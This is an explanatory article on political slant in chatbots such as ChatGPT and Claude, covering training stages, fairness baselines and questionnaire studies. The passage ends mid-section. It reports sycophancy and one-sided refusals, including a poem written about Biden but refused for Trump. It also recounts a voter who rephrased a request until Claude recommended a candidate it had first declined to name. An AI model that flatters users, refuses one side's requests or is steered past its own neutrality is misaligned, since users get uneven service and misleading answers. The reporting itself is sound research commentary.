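# Political bias in ChatGPT-style chatbots as a form of algorithmic bias

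## How does a chatbot produce a political answer, and what can be slanted in it?

Political bias in chatbots is a tendency of products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to favour one side when answering political questions. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write answers. Complaints about the politics of those answers began soon after the products appeared. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by January 2023 researchers in Munich and Hamburg had concluded that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". That spring, *The politics of AI*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, cited this finding alongside examples then circulating on social media.

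Many people call political slant in chatbots an algorithmic bias, a term that usually implies unfairness. "Political slant" means that answers measurably lean towards one political side, whether or not this is unfair to anyone. In studies of the United States, "left-leaning" means closer to the positions of Democrats, and "right-leaning" means closer to those of Republicans.

### How many people ask

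Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, and 49% said they used chatbots. ChatGPT was used by 44%, compared with 24% for Gemini, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share was 34% a year earlier, though Pew worded the question a little differently then. Chatbots were used to search for information by 42% of adults and to get news by 13%.

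Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for election information are much less settled. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) put the figure at 8% in mid-October. A few weeks earlier, a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, had put it at 21% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, gives a range of 8% to 40%. The top figure comes from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and the project attributes the difference to how pollsters ask the question.

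The period a poll asks about makes a large difference to its result. Pew asked whether people were using chatbots for election information at that moment, two to three weeks before the vote. AP-NORC counted everyone who had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Pew also asked about chatbots, whereas AP-NORC asked about AI, which can include the machine-written summaries at the top of search results. By Pew's February count, six in ten adults read those summaries, so at least one adult in ten reads them without using a chatbot. The Princeton researchers caution that even their range may leave out such summaries.

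Surveys also report percentages of different groups. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from caucusai, reported a May 2026 Change Research poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Pew's October survey also found 15%, but of chatbot users, which is roughly the same 8% of adults.

The effect of wording is clearest where both pollsters asked about nearly the same thing. Among Pew's election users, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, or about 3% of all adults, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news site's account of the survey. In the AP-NORC poll, 10% had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. Pew's 8% is the more careful figure for deliberate chatbot use late in a campaign, while the 21% better indicates how many people expect some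 kind of AI to play a part in their preparation.

Of the users in Pew's survey, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere, though with only 427 such users, these shares could be off by nearly six points. Both pollsters asked only about elections, so a student who asks a chatbot about voter identification for an essay could truthfully answer no to either.

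### One question on its way through the system

Suppose that somebody types: "Should voters have to show photo identification?" Most of what shapes the reply happened months earlier, in training.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across a large collection of text. Brookings cites the mix OpenAI published for GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT: 60% from a broad crawl of the web, 22% from curated web content, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. This text could introduce a political slant. If it contains more or better essays against identification laws than for them, or if most of its writers use one side's name for the laws, the model becomes more likely to produce those arguments and that name. Developers also choose what to filter out and what to weight more heavily.

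A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which such a model would probably follow with a question about the capital of Germany. The model might well treat the voter ID question as a line from an opinion poll and write the next line.

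Post-training turns this text-predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on prompts paired with good answers. Timoneda cites research in which 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough for a model to follow instructions that were not among the examples. The few political examples in such a set could therefore shape how the model answers questions on many other political topics.

Developers next train the model on human comparisons. In the method Timoneda describes, the model writes four to nine answers to a prompt and annotators rank them from best to worst. Some companies now have an AI system do part of the ranking. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then adjust the language model until it produces answers that score well. For the voter ID question, one answer might support the laws, another might oppose them, and a third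 might present both cases without taking a side. If annotators rank the third answer highest, the model learns to avoid taking sides. If they mildly prefer the answer that opposes the laws, and show that preference across thousands of prompts, the model learns the preference too. Annotators also tend to reward agreement, which can produce sycophancy, where the model adapts its answers to what the user seems to believe.

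The annotators work from rules, and the rules contain political judgements. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution. Timoneda points out that to write such a document, a company has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Whether voters *should* show identification looks like a matter of opinion, but whether identification laws reduce turnout is an empirical question, which a company could reasonably want its chatbot to answer directly. Many political questions combine matters of opinion with empirical ones.

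The model receives the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, before the user's message. The prompt might include a line such as "On contested political topics, present the main positions and do not give an opinion." The answers then depend heavily on which topics count as contested. A company can rewrite that line in an afternoon and change the answers in every conversation at once. It can also add a classifier that blocks some requests before they reach the model, or a filter that alters an answer before the user sees it.

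The product may also search the web and add what it finds to the model's input. Searching for "voter ID fraud" will bring back different pages from searching for "voter ID suppression", and the user can't see which query was used unless the product displays it. Search can slant an answer even if nobody intends it to. In *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2026, the Columbia political scientist Yamil Velez warned that current tools probably help candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Some campaigns now publish material in formats they think chatbots favour, such as bullet points.

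Finally, ChatGPT's memory feature lets it draw on a summary of a user's earlier conversations, so someone who once asked for help with a county party's newsletter may get a different emphasis from someone who asked for help with a naturalisation form. The Princeton researchers note that even with memory off, the model can often still access the user's full name, rough location and some usage data.

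The model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. In April 2023, when Brookings researchers gave GPT-4 the statement that prosecutors should prosecute low-level offences such as shoplifting, it sometimes returned "Support" and sometimes "Not support". A screenshot of one outrageous answer therefore can't establish a slant, because that requires asking the question many times.

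Outsiders see a chatbot's finished text and only the part of the process that companies disclose. Timoneda thinks an observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. Finding the cause takes experiments on models at separate stages of training.

### The model and the product

Many researchers use code to send questions through the API, the interface for developers, instead of using the chatbot itself. This bypasses most of the product around the model. There is usually no company system prompt or memory, and no web search unless the researcher requests it. The API is the right tool for isolating the model because it makes it easy to ask a question a thousand times under identical conditions.

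Testing the bare model through the API is a poorer guide to what the public reads than testing the app. The chatbot's system prompt might suppress an opinion that the bare model would give, or a web search might introduce a slant that the bare model lacks. Two studies of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" can therefore disagree without either being wrong, if one tested the API and the other the app. The app is also hard to test consistently, because the company can change it during a study and each account has its own history.

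### The forms slant can take

The most obvious slant is a stated opinion, such as "Yes, states should require photo identification; it is a reasonable thing to ask." Chatbots seldom give one when asked whom to vote for. Just before the 2026 midterms, the Princeton researchers had 160 people use their own accounts to ask ChatGPT election questions. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

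A chatbot can decline to take sides and still make a stronger case for one of them. For example, an answer about voter ID laws might say: "Supporters say the laws prevent fraud. Opponents point out that many older and poorer citizens have no current licence, that replacing a lost birth certificate takes time and money, and that rural offices keep short hours." The answer states no opinion of its own, but it backs only the opponents' position with reasons. Brookings found a real case in 2023 when it asked ChatGPT, in separate questions, whether Joe Biden was a good president and whether Donald Trump had been one. ChatGPT began both answers by professing neutrality, then listed some of Biden's "notable accomplishments" and none of Trump's.

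The choice of a few words can also slant an answer. "Several states have passed election integrity laws" and "several states have passed voter suppression laws" may refer to the same statutes.

Slant in refusals is harder to spot, because a user who is refused rarely knows what a user on the other side received. If a request for an essay in favour of voter ID brings 600 fluent words and a request for the opposing essay brings "I'd rather not write one-sided political content," each reply looks defensible alone. In April 2023 the Brookings researchers confirmed a claim from Twitter that ChatGPT would write a poem about Biden but not one about Trump; by early May it wrote both. Timoneda treats refusals as results and includes among them any evasive answer that takes no position. A study that discards such replies as missing data could miss a slant that appears only in them.

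A chatbot that refuses to say how to vote may also name a candidate when asked differently. The New York Times report describes a Los Angeles Democrat who sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked how to vote. Claude declined, but after she asked for progressive groups' guides and strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. A Georgia voter got ChatGPT to name a candidate by asking whose record was the most libertarian. Both answers suited the person who asked, which does not by itself make them slanted. The test would be whether a conservative in Los Angeles who asked for conservative guides got the same help.

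An answer can also be slanted by the sources it cites and the facts it omits. An answer on voter ID that cites only the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or only the American Civil Liberties Union, which has fought such laws in court, will be slanted even if it quotes its source accurately. The sentence "Critics say that these laws shut out people who have no driving licence" accurately reports the criticism but omits that states with strict photo requirements generally offer a free identity card. Omissions are the hardest of these slants to catch because the reader has to know the missing fact already.

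### Slanted, false, or merely unwelcome

People who call a chatbot biased may mean that it favored one side, got something wrong, or told them something they did not like. These often occur together, but not always.

The answer above that gave reasons only against voter ID laws would be slanted even if every sentence in it were true, and an opponent of the laws might not notice. A chatbot that gives the wrong closing time for polling stations across a state may keep people from voting, but the error is not slanted if it misleads everyone alike. Chatbots did make mistakes about voting before the 2026 midterms, as McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). These mistakes are evidence of slant only if they help one side more than the other.

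An answer can also be accurate and even-handed and still annoy people. "Most Americans favour a photo ID requirement, and proven cases of one person voting in another's name at the polls are rare" contains a fact unwelcome to each side of the voter ID debate. Whether an answer irritates or satisfies a reader is therefore weak evidence of whether it is slanted. The Cornell researcher David Rand told the New York Times that these tools tend to mirror their users' biases, and few people complain about an answer that agrees with them.

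A factual error, such as a wrong closing time, can be checked by looking up the correct answer, but a critic who calls an answer slanted needs a baseline for what an unslanted one would look like. On voter ID laws, different baselines would produce very different answers. One would give each side equal space. Another would divide space by public support, which would give most of the answer to the laws' defenders. A third would follow the research about fraud and turnout, and might please neither camp. Brookings concluded in 2023 that an unbiased chatbot was an impossible goal, because what one person considers neutral another may see as biased.

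## In what sense is political slant an algorithmic bias?

The usual definition of algorithmic bias comes from *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), in which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. One of their examples was software that advises a bank on loans. If it marks down applicants who have repeatedly failed to pay their debts, it discriminates systematically but on reasonable grounds, so it isn't biased. It is biased if it also marks down applicants whose surnames suggest an ethnic minority. If a random fault loses one good applicant a loan, that is unfair to the applicant but isn't bias, because it follows no pattern.

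Whether a chatbot's slant is systematic has to be measured, and the result can depend on the test conditions. The Washington Post reported that ChatGPT gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the newspaper for limiting answers to 30 words and reports that ChatGPT usually presented both sides under more realistic conditions. A slant that appears whenever answers have to be very short is still a pattern, but most users would rarely encounter it.

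Unfairness is harder to establish, partly because "bias" also has a neutral technical meaning. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) first defines a system as biased to the extent that it relies on prior expectations instead of the case in front of it. A model that expects "Paris" after "the capital of France is" would be biased in this sense, but harmlessly. The paper therefore defines harmful bias separately, as reliance on information that is morally unacceptable to use. Measurement can show what information a model relies on, but people have to decide whether using it is acceptable.

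### Pre-existing, technical and emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum classified biases by source. One kind, pre-existing bias, is present in society or in the designers' attitudes before anyone builds the system. A chatbot can acquire it from the text used in pretraining or from the preferences of the annotators who rank its answers.

Technical bias comes from the limits of a tool or from the way its makers turn a human judgement into something a computer can calculate. Friedman and Nissenbaum described airline reservation systems that could show only a few flights per screen. Travel agents mostly booked from the first screen, so the ranking rule decided which airlines got the business. Reward models can create a similar problem. If six annotators in ten prefer an answer that opposes voter ID laws, the chatbot may give that answer nearly every time.

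Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. If a party reverses its position on tariffs after a model's training ends, the chatbot may go on describing the old position. Language may be another cause. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the models' neutral point as the choice of model did. A developer who checks neutrality only in English could therefore release a chatbot that is slanted in Turkish. The Turkish slant would be emergent bias if it came from a mismatch between testing and use, but it could also be pre-existing bias from the Turkish training text.

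The user's identity can have a similar effect. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models were more likely to give older people conservative-aligned answers to factual questions, and younger people liberal-aligned ones. All of these sources of bias can arise without anyone intending to favour a side.

### How slant differs from bias in hiring and sentencing

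Research on hiring has an unusually clear test for unfairness. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether each candidate in a pair should get a telephone interview. The paired profiles were identical except for a name typical of Black or white Americans. Over 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviews for candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair, since the candidates were equally qualified. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also found an advantage for Black and female candidates across 29 models, along with a penalty for disabled candidates.

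When a biased hiring algorithm rejects an applicant who deserved an interview, the person harmed is easy to identify. When a chatbot gives slanted answers about voter ID, any harm is spread across the users who hear a weaker case for one side and the people whose views it describes badly. It is often hard to say what any one of them has lost.

Some political slants resemble the hiring cases, because one group gets worse service. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured the perplexity of ten models on political texts in 37 languages. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. It was higher for texts from far-right and nationalist parties than for those from social democrats, and parties with higher perplexity also tended to get worse translations. A nationalist politician who relies on a model to translate a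 speech may therefore be at a disadvantage whatever the speech is about.

Lerner and Yvon also ranked party families on a scale from 0 to 4, where a fair model would give each a 2. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3 and nationalists between 0.4 and 0.8, but the models did not simply favor the left, since mainstream conservatives scored above 2 on every model, ahead of liberal parties.

Hiring and sentencing tools also predict something that researchers can later check. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) uses this to break the gap between two groups' results into four parts. The first is the gap in the outcome an employer cares about, such as job performance. The other three are the effects of choosing a stand-in for that outcome (such as a manager's ratings), leaving out relevant information, and training the tool imperfectly. The parts add up exactly to the total gap,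 so an auditor could in principle work out how much of it came from the tool's design. This method requires a true outcome, which a question such as "Should voters have to show photo identification?" does not have.

People can disagree about whether a tool is fair even when its predictions can be checked against outcomes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then showed that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

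Another question is whether political opinions deserve the same protection as race and sex. Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that political bias can do similar harm to racial and gender bias, and may be harder to remove because people are less ashamed of it. He cites an experiment in which participants awarded a scholarship to one of two students. Most chose the student who shared their politics, even when the other had better grades. If people label training data with the same bias, a model will learn it.

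One objection to treating political slant like racial or gender bias is that people choose their politics. Peters replies that political orientation seems to be partly biological. A belief can also deserve protection even if people choose it, as with religion. In 2022, Peters wrote that Germany and the EU protected political belief from discrimination, but that the UK and many US states did not protect it in the same way as race or sex. He also accepts that it is fair to target some extremist views, and that it is difficult to say which views count as extremist.

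His main examples are decisions about people, such as a hiring tool that marks down a qualified conservative. If a chatbot rejected a CV because the applicant was treasurer of the College Republicans, that would be a clear case of algorithmic bias. If the same chatbot says that voter ID laws are a bad idea, it disfavours an opinion, but this may not disadvantage the applicant.

### Four baselines for fairness

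In the hiring study, the baseline was obvious: identical candidates should get identical answers. For political answers, people have proposed several baselines.

One standard of neutrality is to match the public's opinions. If 55% of people support a policy, a chatbot asked many times whether it agrees should say yes about 55% of the time. This is easy to check against polls, but *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has shown why the distribution of public opinion should count as neutral. This standard would also require a chatbot to give different answers in different countries and to change them whenever public opinion shifted.

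Another baseline is equal treatment of mirror-image requests, which a tester checks by swapping the sides in a request and comparing the results. *Poli-Bias* (2026) did this for international conflicts, with 5,600 pairs of prompts about legally equivalent actions by different countries. All seven models in the study treated countries in tension or active conflict less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. The fictional countries are a useful control because models are somewhat inconsistent even when no politics is involved. Amayuelas and colleagues made a similar comparison between passages for and against a position, and graded 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. This baseline can produce false balance when two requests mirror each other in wording but the evidence behind them is very unequal.

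A chatbot could instead aim for answers that users on both sides judge to be neutral. Stray and colleagues formally define this as maximum equal approval. They ask people on each side of an issue to rate a set of answers, then rule out any answer that could be replaced with one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

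In a test with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, answers with a short paragraph for each side did best most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. People approved of these answers less than of answers that took their own side, but by under 10% on average. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), the project's lead researcher bases neutrality on the equal dignity of people who hold opposing views, even if the views are not equally good.

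Partisans don't always approve of answers that favour their side. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, described a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers. But users may approve of an answer because they don't know what it leaves out. Somebody also has to decide which groups count as sides, and Stray is unsure whether a chatbot should offer flat-earthers an answer they would endorse.

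The last baseline is to follow the evidence where a question is factual. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, stated it clearly in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023). A chatbot may say that vaccines do not cause autism, because the evidence supports this, but should generally not take a side on whether abortion or the death penalty is justified. Under this baseline, accurate answers do not count as biased, but it offers little help in deciding which facts to include.

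### One result, four verdicts

Suppose pollsters ask Americans whether the government should ban petrol-powered leaf blowers, and 80% of Democrats, 30% of Republicans and 55% of the public say yes. A tester asks a chatbot the same question many times, and it agrees with the ban in 70% of runs.

| Baseline | What would count as unslanted | Verdict on 70% | What the tester still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
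| Match the public | Agreeing in 55% of runs | 15 points too high, towards the Democrats | Enough runs to rule out chance |
| Treat mirror images alike | Agreeing equally often with a ban and with keeping leaf blowers legal | None yet | The result for the reversed question |
| Be judged neutral by both sides | High and equal approval from supporters and opponents of the ban | None yet | Ratings of the chatbot's actual answers |
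| Follow the evidence | Agreeing with factual claims that the evidence supports | Does not apply to "should" | A factual claim to test |

Even the verdict in the first row is uncertain. If the tester asked the question only 20 times and the chatbot agreed 14 times, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way, and the true rate could easily be 55%. With 1,000 runs, the margin would be about three points. "Match the public" could also mean siding with the majority. In that case the chatbot should support the ban every time, so 70% would be too low and would count as a lean towards the Republicans.

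The answers to the reversed question could also change how the result is interpreted. If the chatbot agrees in 70% of runs that leaf blowers should stay legal, its answers show a tendency to agree and no preference about leaf blowers. If it agrees in only 30%, its answers favour the ban, which would be a slant by the mirror-image baseline even if the whole country wanted a ban.

The poll records what people think of the ban, so it can't replace users' ratings of the answers. The tester would also have to group people by their view of the ban instead of by party, counting the 30% of Republicans who support it as supporters. If 65% of supporters and 63% of opponents approved of the answers, the chatbot would come close to equal approval, though a better answer might raise approval in both groups.

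To apply the evidence baseline, the tester could ask whether a particular petrol model is louder than a particular battery one. If measurements show that it is, the chatbot should say so every time. A chatbot that agreed in 70% of runs would be wrong in the other 30%, and moving it closer to a public split 55 to 45 would make it less accurate.

### Should slant be called algorithmic bias?

Rozado made one of the earliest detailed cases for calling political slant an algorithmic bias. *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* begins with a definition of algorithmic bias much like Friedman and Nissenbaum's, then reports that 14 of 15 political questionnaires classed ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. He considered this unfair because a product for the whole public should not favour some lawful opinions over others when evidence cannot settle the matter. He also objected that ChatGPT often claimed to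 be neutral while taking sides. That objection holds even if perfect neutrality is impossible, because a company can avoid promising it.

Rozado's strongest evidence came from testing whether the filter OpenAI used to detect hateful content treated the same insults differently depending on whom they targeted. For *Danger in the Machine* (2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, he combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insulting sentences, and tested all of them with each group as the target. The filter was more likely to flag an insult as hateful if it was about women than about men, and about liberals than about conservatives.

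Rozado observed that few people would count liberals among the groups that face more discrimination and so might warrant stronger protection. The effects were modest. The choice of ideological group explained about 7% of the variation in the filter's scores, and the choice of party label about 2%. The test examined a filter from January 2023, not the answers of today's chatbots. Still, it closely resembles the hiring studies, because the sentences were identical and a flag could lead an app to block a user's text or close an account.

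Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, rejects the label "bias" for political slant. He argues that the word implies a departure from a neutral ideal, and that neutrality is neither possible nor desirable in a system that developers train to be harmless and honest. Those aims already contain values, which he regards as closer to the left's.

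Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, agree with part of this. They point out that even moderate views are a political position and that saying nothing can help whichever side is already stronger. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, so a chatbot can be more or less neutral even if none is perfectly neutral. Hagendorff's argument also covers only the slants that his values justify, so it would not explain one-sided refusals such as the one over the Trump poem in 2023.

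A more limited objection is that having an opinion is not discrimination. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the Free Systems newsletter, notes that almost 90% of the urban US dailies that covered politics in 1870 openly advertised their link to a party. A reader who bought a Republican paper knew what to expect and could buy a Democratic one instead. On this view, a chatbot that declares its politics and has competitors is no more unfair than those newspapers. Fisher and colleagues list disclosing slant and offering models with different slants among the ways to approximate neutrality. The comparison works less well for a chatbot that presents itself as impartial, or for someone whose employer or school provides only one chatbot.

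These objections are a good reason to use the label "algorithmic bias" more narrowly. It fits best where people get worse service because of their politics, as with one-sided refusals, uneven moderation, poorer translations or rejected job applications. It fits least well where a chatbot openly gives an opinion on a question of values. One-sided framing by a supposedly neutral chatbot falls in between, and whether it counts as bias depends on the baseline used for comparison.

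Anyone who calls a slant an algorithmic bias claims more than that a chatbot leans left or right. They need to show that the pattern recurs in ordinary use, say who is worse off because of it, and defend a baseline that suits the kind of question. They also have to call it a bias if the slant runs the other way, as Gao and colleagues did when the hiring gap reversed. They do not have to show that the company intended the slant or that the answers were false. In the leaf blower example, a critic who called the 15-point gap a bias would have to explain why a chatbot should agree with a ban exactly as often as the public does.

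## What do political questionnaires show about chatbots?

The claim that ChatGPT leans left came from questionnaires designed for people. Rozado used 15 of them, and the January 2023 work from Munich and Hamburg also used them in part. Later that year, the Washington Post and Forbes reported the claim from a study that used the Political Compass Test, one of the most popular of these questionnaires.

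The test has been online since 2001 and has 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people." Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no middle option. The website converts their answers into two scores between −10 and +10. The economic score runs from left to right and the social score from libertarian to authoritarian, so anyone with two negative scores falls in the "libertarian left" quarter of the chart.

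### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, wanted to measure ChatGPT's politics without relying on the test's own scoring. They gave the model all the statements in one prompt and asked it to answer each as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. Because answers vary by chance, they repeated this 100 times, shuffling the statements each time. They scored every answer from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree", then averaged the 100 answers to each statement. Across the repetitions, answers to a single statement often ranged from 0 to 3.

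This gave them three lists of 62 averages: the default answers, the imitation Democrat's and the imitation Republican's. To compare the lists, they fitted a straight line:

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × partisan answer

Once both lists are on a standard scale, β₁ is the correlation between them. It is 1 if the default answers rise and fall exactly with the partisan's, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposites.

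The default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the imitation Democrat's answers. Their correlation with the imitation Republican's was −0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was similar in Brazil and Britain, where the default answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of an imitation supporter of Lula, the left-wing Brazilian president, and 0.98 with those of an imitation Labour Party supporter.

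To check their result, Motoki and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to answer as radical partisans. The correlation between its default answers and the Democrat's stayed high, at 0.94, and the correlation with the Republican's fell to −0.86. When they replaced the political statements with 62 neutral ones, the default answers closely matched those of both partisans. This suggests that the word "Democrat" alone did not produce the result.

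The team expected an unbiased model to correlate with neither party, which is a debatable baseline for this study. The test includes a statement about the superiority of one's own race, which most members of both parties would presumably reject. A model that also rejected it would agree with both parties without being partisan.

### The objections

The best-known critique is *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an article in the AI Snake Oil newsletter by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They pointed out that the team had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, instead of ChatGPT.

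Narayanan and Kapoor then gave ChatGPT the 62 statements and asked for its opinion. With GPT-4, it declined 52 times (84%) and answered directly five times. In the other five cases, it disclaimed personal opinions but gave a view anyway. The free version, which ran on GPT-3.5, declined 33 times and answered directly 24 times. When they insisted on one of the four options, both versions answered directly about 80% of the time. The original study used an even stricter prompt, which the model never refused.

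A user who asked ChatGPT about free markets in 2023 would therefore often have received no opinion. Some of the refusals could be slanted, because AI Snake Oil counted an answer as a refusal even if it then reported what scientists or economists think. The two researchers thought a chatbot should never give personal opinions, so they considered 24 direct answers out of 62 a poor result.

Forced choices can also make a chatbot's opinions look firmer than they are. In April 2023, Brookings gave ChatGPT opposite versions of political claims, each in a new chat, and found that GPT-4 could reject both. A questionnaire with only one version would have recorded that rejection as a firm opinion.

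Colin Fraser raised a more damaging objection in an analysis that AI Snake Oil added to the article. The original prompt always asked for the Democrat's answer before the Republican's. When Fraser reversed the order, the model's "own" answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. Perhaps the model tended to repeat the choice it had just written. The neutral statements could not have exposed this fault, because the two imitation partisans answered them similarly anyway. Fraser also found signs that the model stopped following the task partway through the long list and began answering every statement the same way.

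In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) suggested that a chatbot's political bias might not exist independently of the people who use it. On this view, a slant on questions that nobody asks has no practical importance, and researchers need records of real conversations. This is a good argument against treating a questionnaire score as a measure of what the public reads, but a less persuasive reason to ignore questionnaires, because a tendency that appears under forced choice may also affect how a model words an essay or which facts it selects.

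### Comparing models with real people

Another weakness was that the team compared the model's answers with its own imitations of Democrats and Republicans. A few months earlier, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) had used real people's answers instead. It compared how nine models and 60 groups of Americans answered 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys.

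Santurkar and colleagues read off the probability that a model assigned to each lettered option, so they did not need to ask each question many times. They set aside the option to refuse and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%, which made the results look like those of a poll. A model might give 70% to A and 20% to B, for example, with the rest on C and D.

They compared two such splits using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of options people must be moved to turn one split into the other. Moving everyone by one option gives a distance of 1, as does moving half of them by two options, while moving half of them by one option gives 0.5. The order of the options therefore matters. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". A simple count of mismatches would treat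 the two models as equally wrong.

Suppose a question has four ordered options and a model always chooses the second. Democrats split 40%/40%/10%/10% across the options, and Republicans split 10%/20%/30%/40%. Because the model always chooses the same option, its distance from each party is the average number of steps between that party's answers and option 2.

| Option | Steps from option 2 | Democrats | Steps × share | Republicans | Steps × share |
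|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 0.7 | | 1.2 |

The largest possible distance with four options is three steps, so dividing by three puts the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is closer to the Democrats, at a distance of about 0.23, than to the Republicans, at 0.40. Santurkar and colleagues subtract the distance from 1 and average over all the questions to get an agreement score. Here the scores would be 0.77 for the Democrats and 0.60 for the Republicans.

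On this measure, a model can score high agreement by having no clear answer. A model that spread its answers evenly, 25% on each option, would be 0.20 from the Democrats and 0.17 from the Republicans. It would be nearer to both parties than the model that always chose option 2, and it would appear to lean Republican even though it had ignored the question.

Ada, a small OpenAI model that had only been pretrained, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with every ideological group from very conservative to very liberal. Text-davinci-003, the model in the disputed ChatGPT study, scored lower with all of them. It tended to put nearly all its probability on one option, to the point of giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

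Text-davinci-003 still leaned left, scoring 0.72 with liberals, 0.68 with conservatives and 0.66 with the very conservative. Fraser's objection does not apply here, because the model's answers were its own and the parties' answers came from real people. But a gap of 0.04 between liberals and conservatives suggests a much weaker lean than correlations of 0.96 and −0.12 do. This is partly because many of the Pew questions were about subjects such as privacy or personal relationships, on which the parties differ less. The lean also varied by topic, and the model's answers on religion were conservative.

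The team that had tested ChatGPT later used real survey answers too. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) is the closest thing to a reply to the critics. The team tested GPT-4 over 200 rounds and requested each imitation separately, so the order of the parties could no longer affect the results. They asked GPT-4 to answer 19 Pew questions as an average American, then related its answers to those of actual left-wing Americans. The slope of the line was 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the real American average, so the imitation American was further left than the real one.

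With only 19 questions, the margin of error around GPT-4's slope is more than 0.3, wide enough to include the public's figure. The prompt still required the model to choose an option without explanation. A model can also misjudge the average American without favouring the left in its own answers. Motoki and colleagues acknowledged the complaint that people do not use chatbots this way, and added a test of written paragraphs. The paragraphs leaned left on most themes but right on some, including US military supremacy.

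### Newer models

Questionnaires still put most models on the left. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models available in late 2025 through an API. Each model took the Political Compass Test and two similar tests, SapplyValues and 8 Values, ten times. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 landed in the libertarian left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was left of centre on economics but about half a point onto the authoritarian side.

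SapplyValues helps to show what "libertarian" means here. It has one scale for attitudes to authority and another for progressive or conservative views on culture, which the Political Compass combines. These are the average scores for six of the models:

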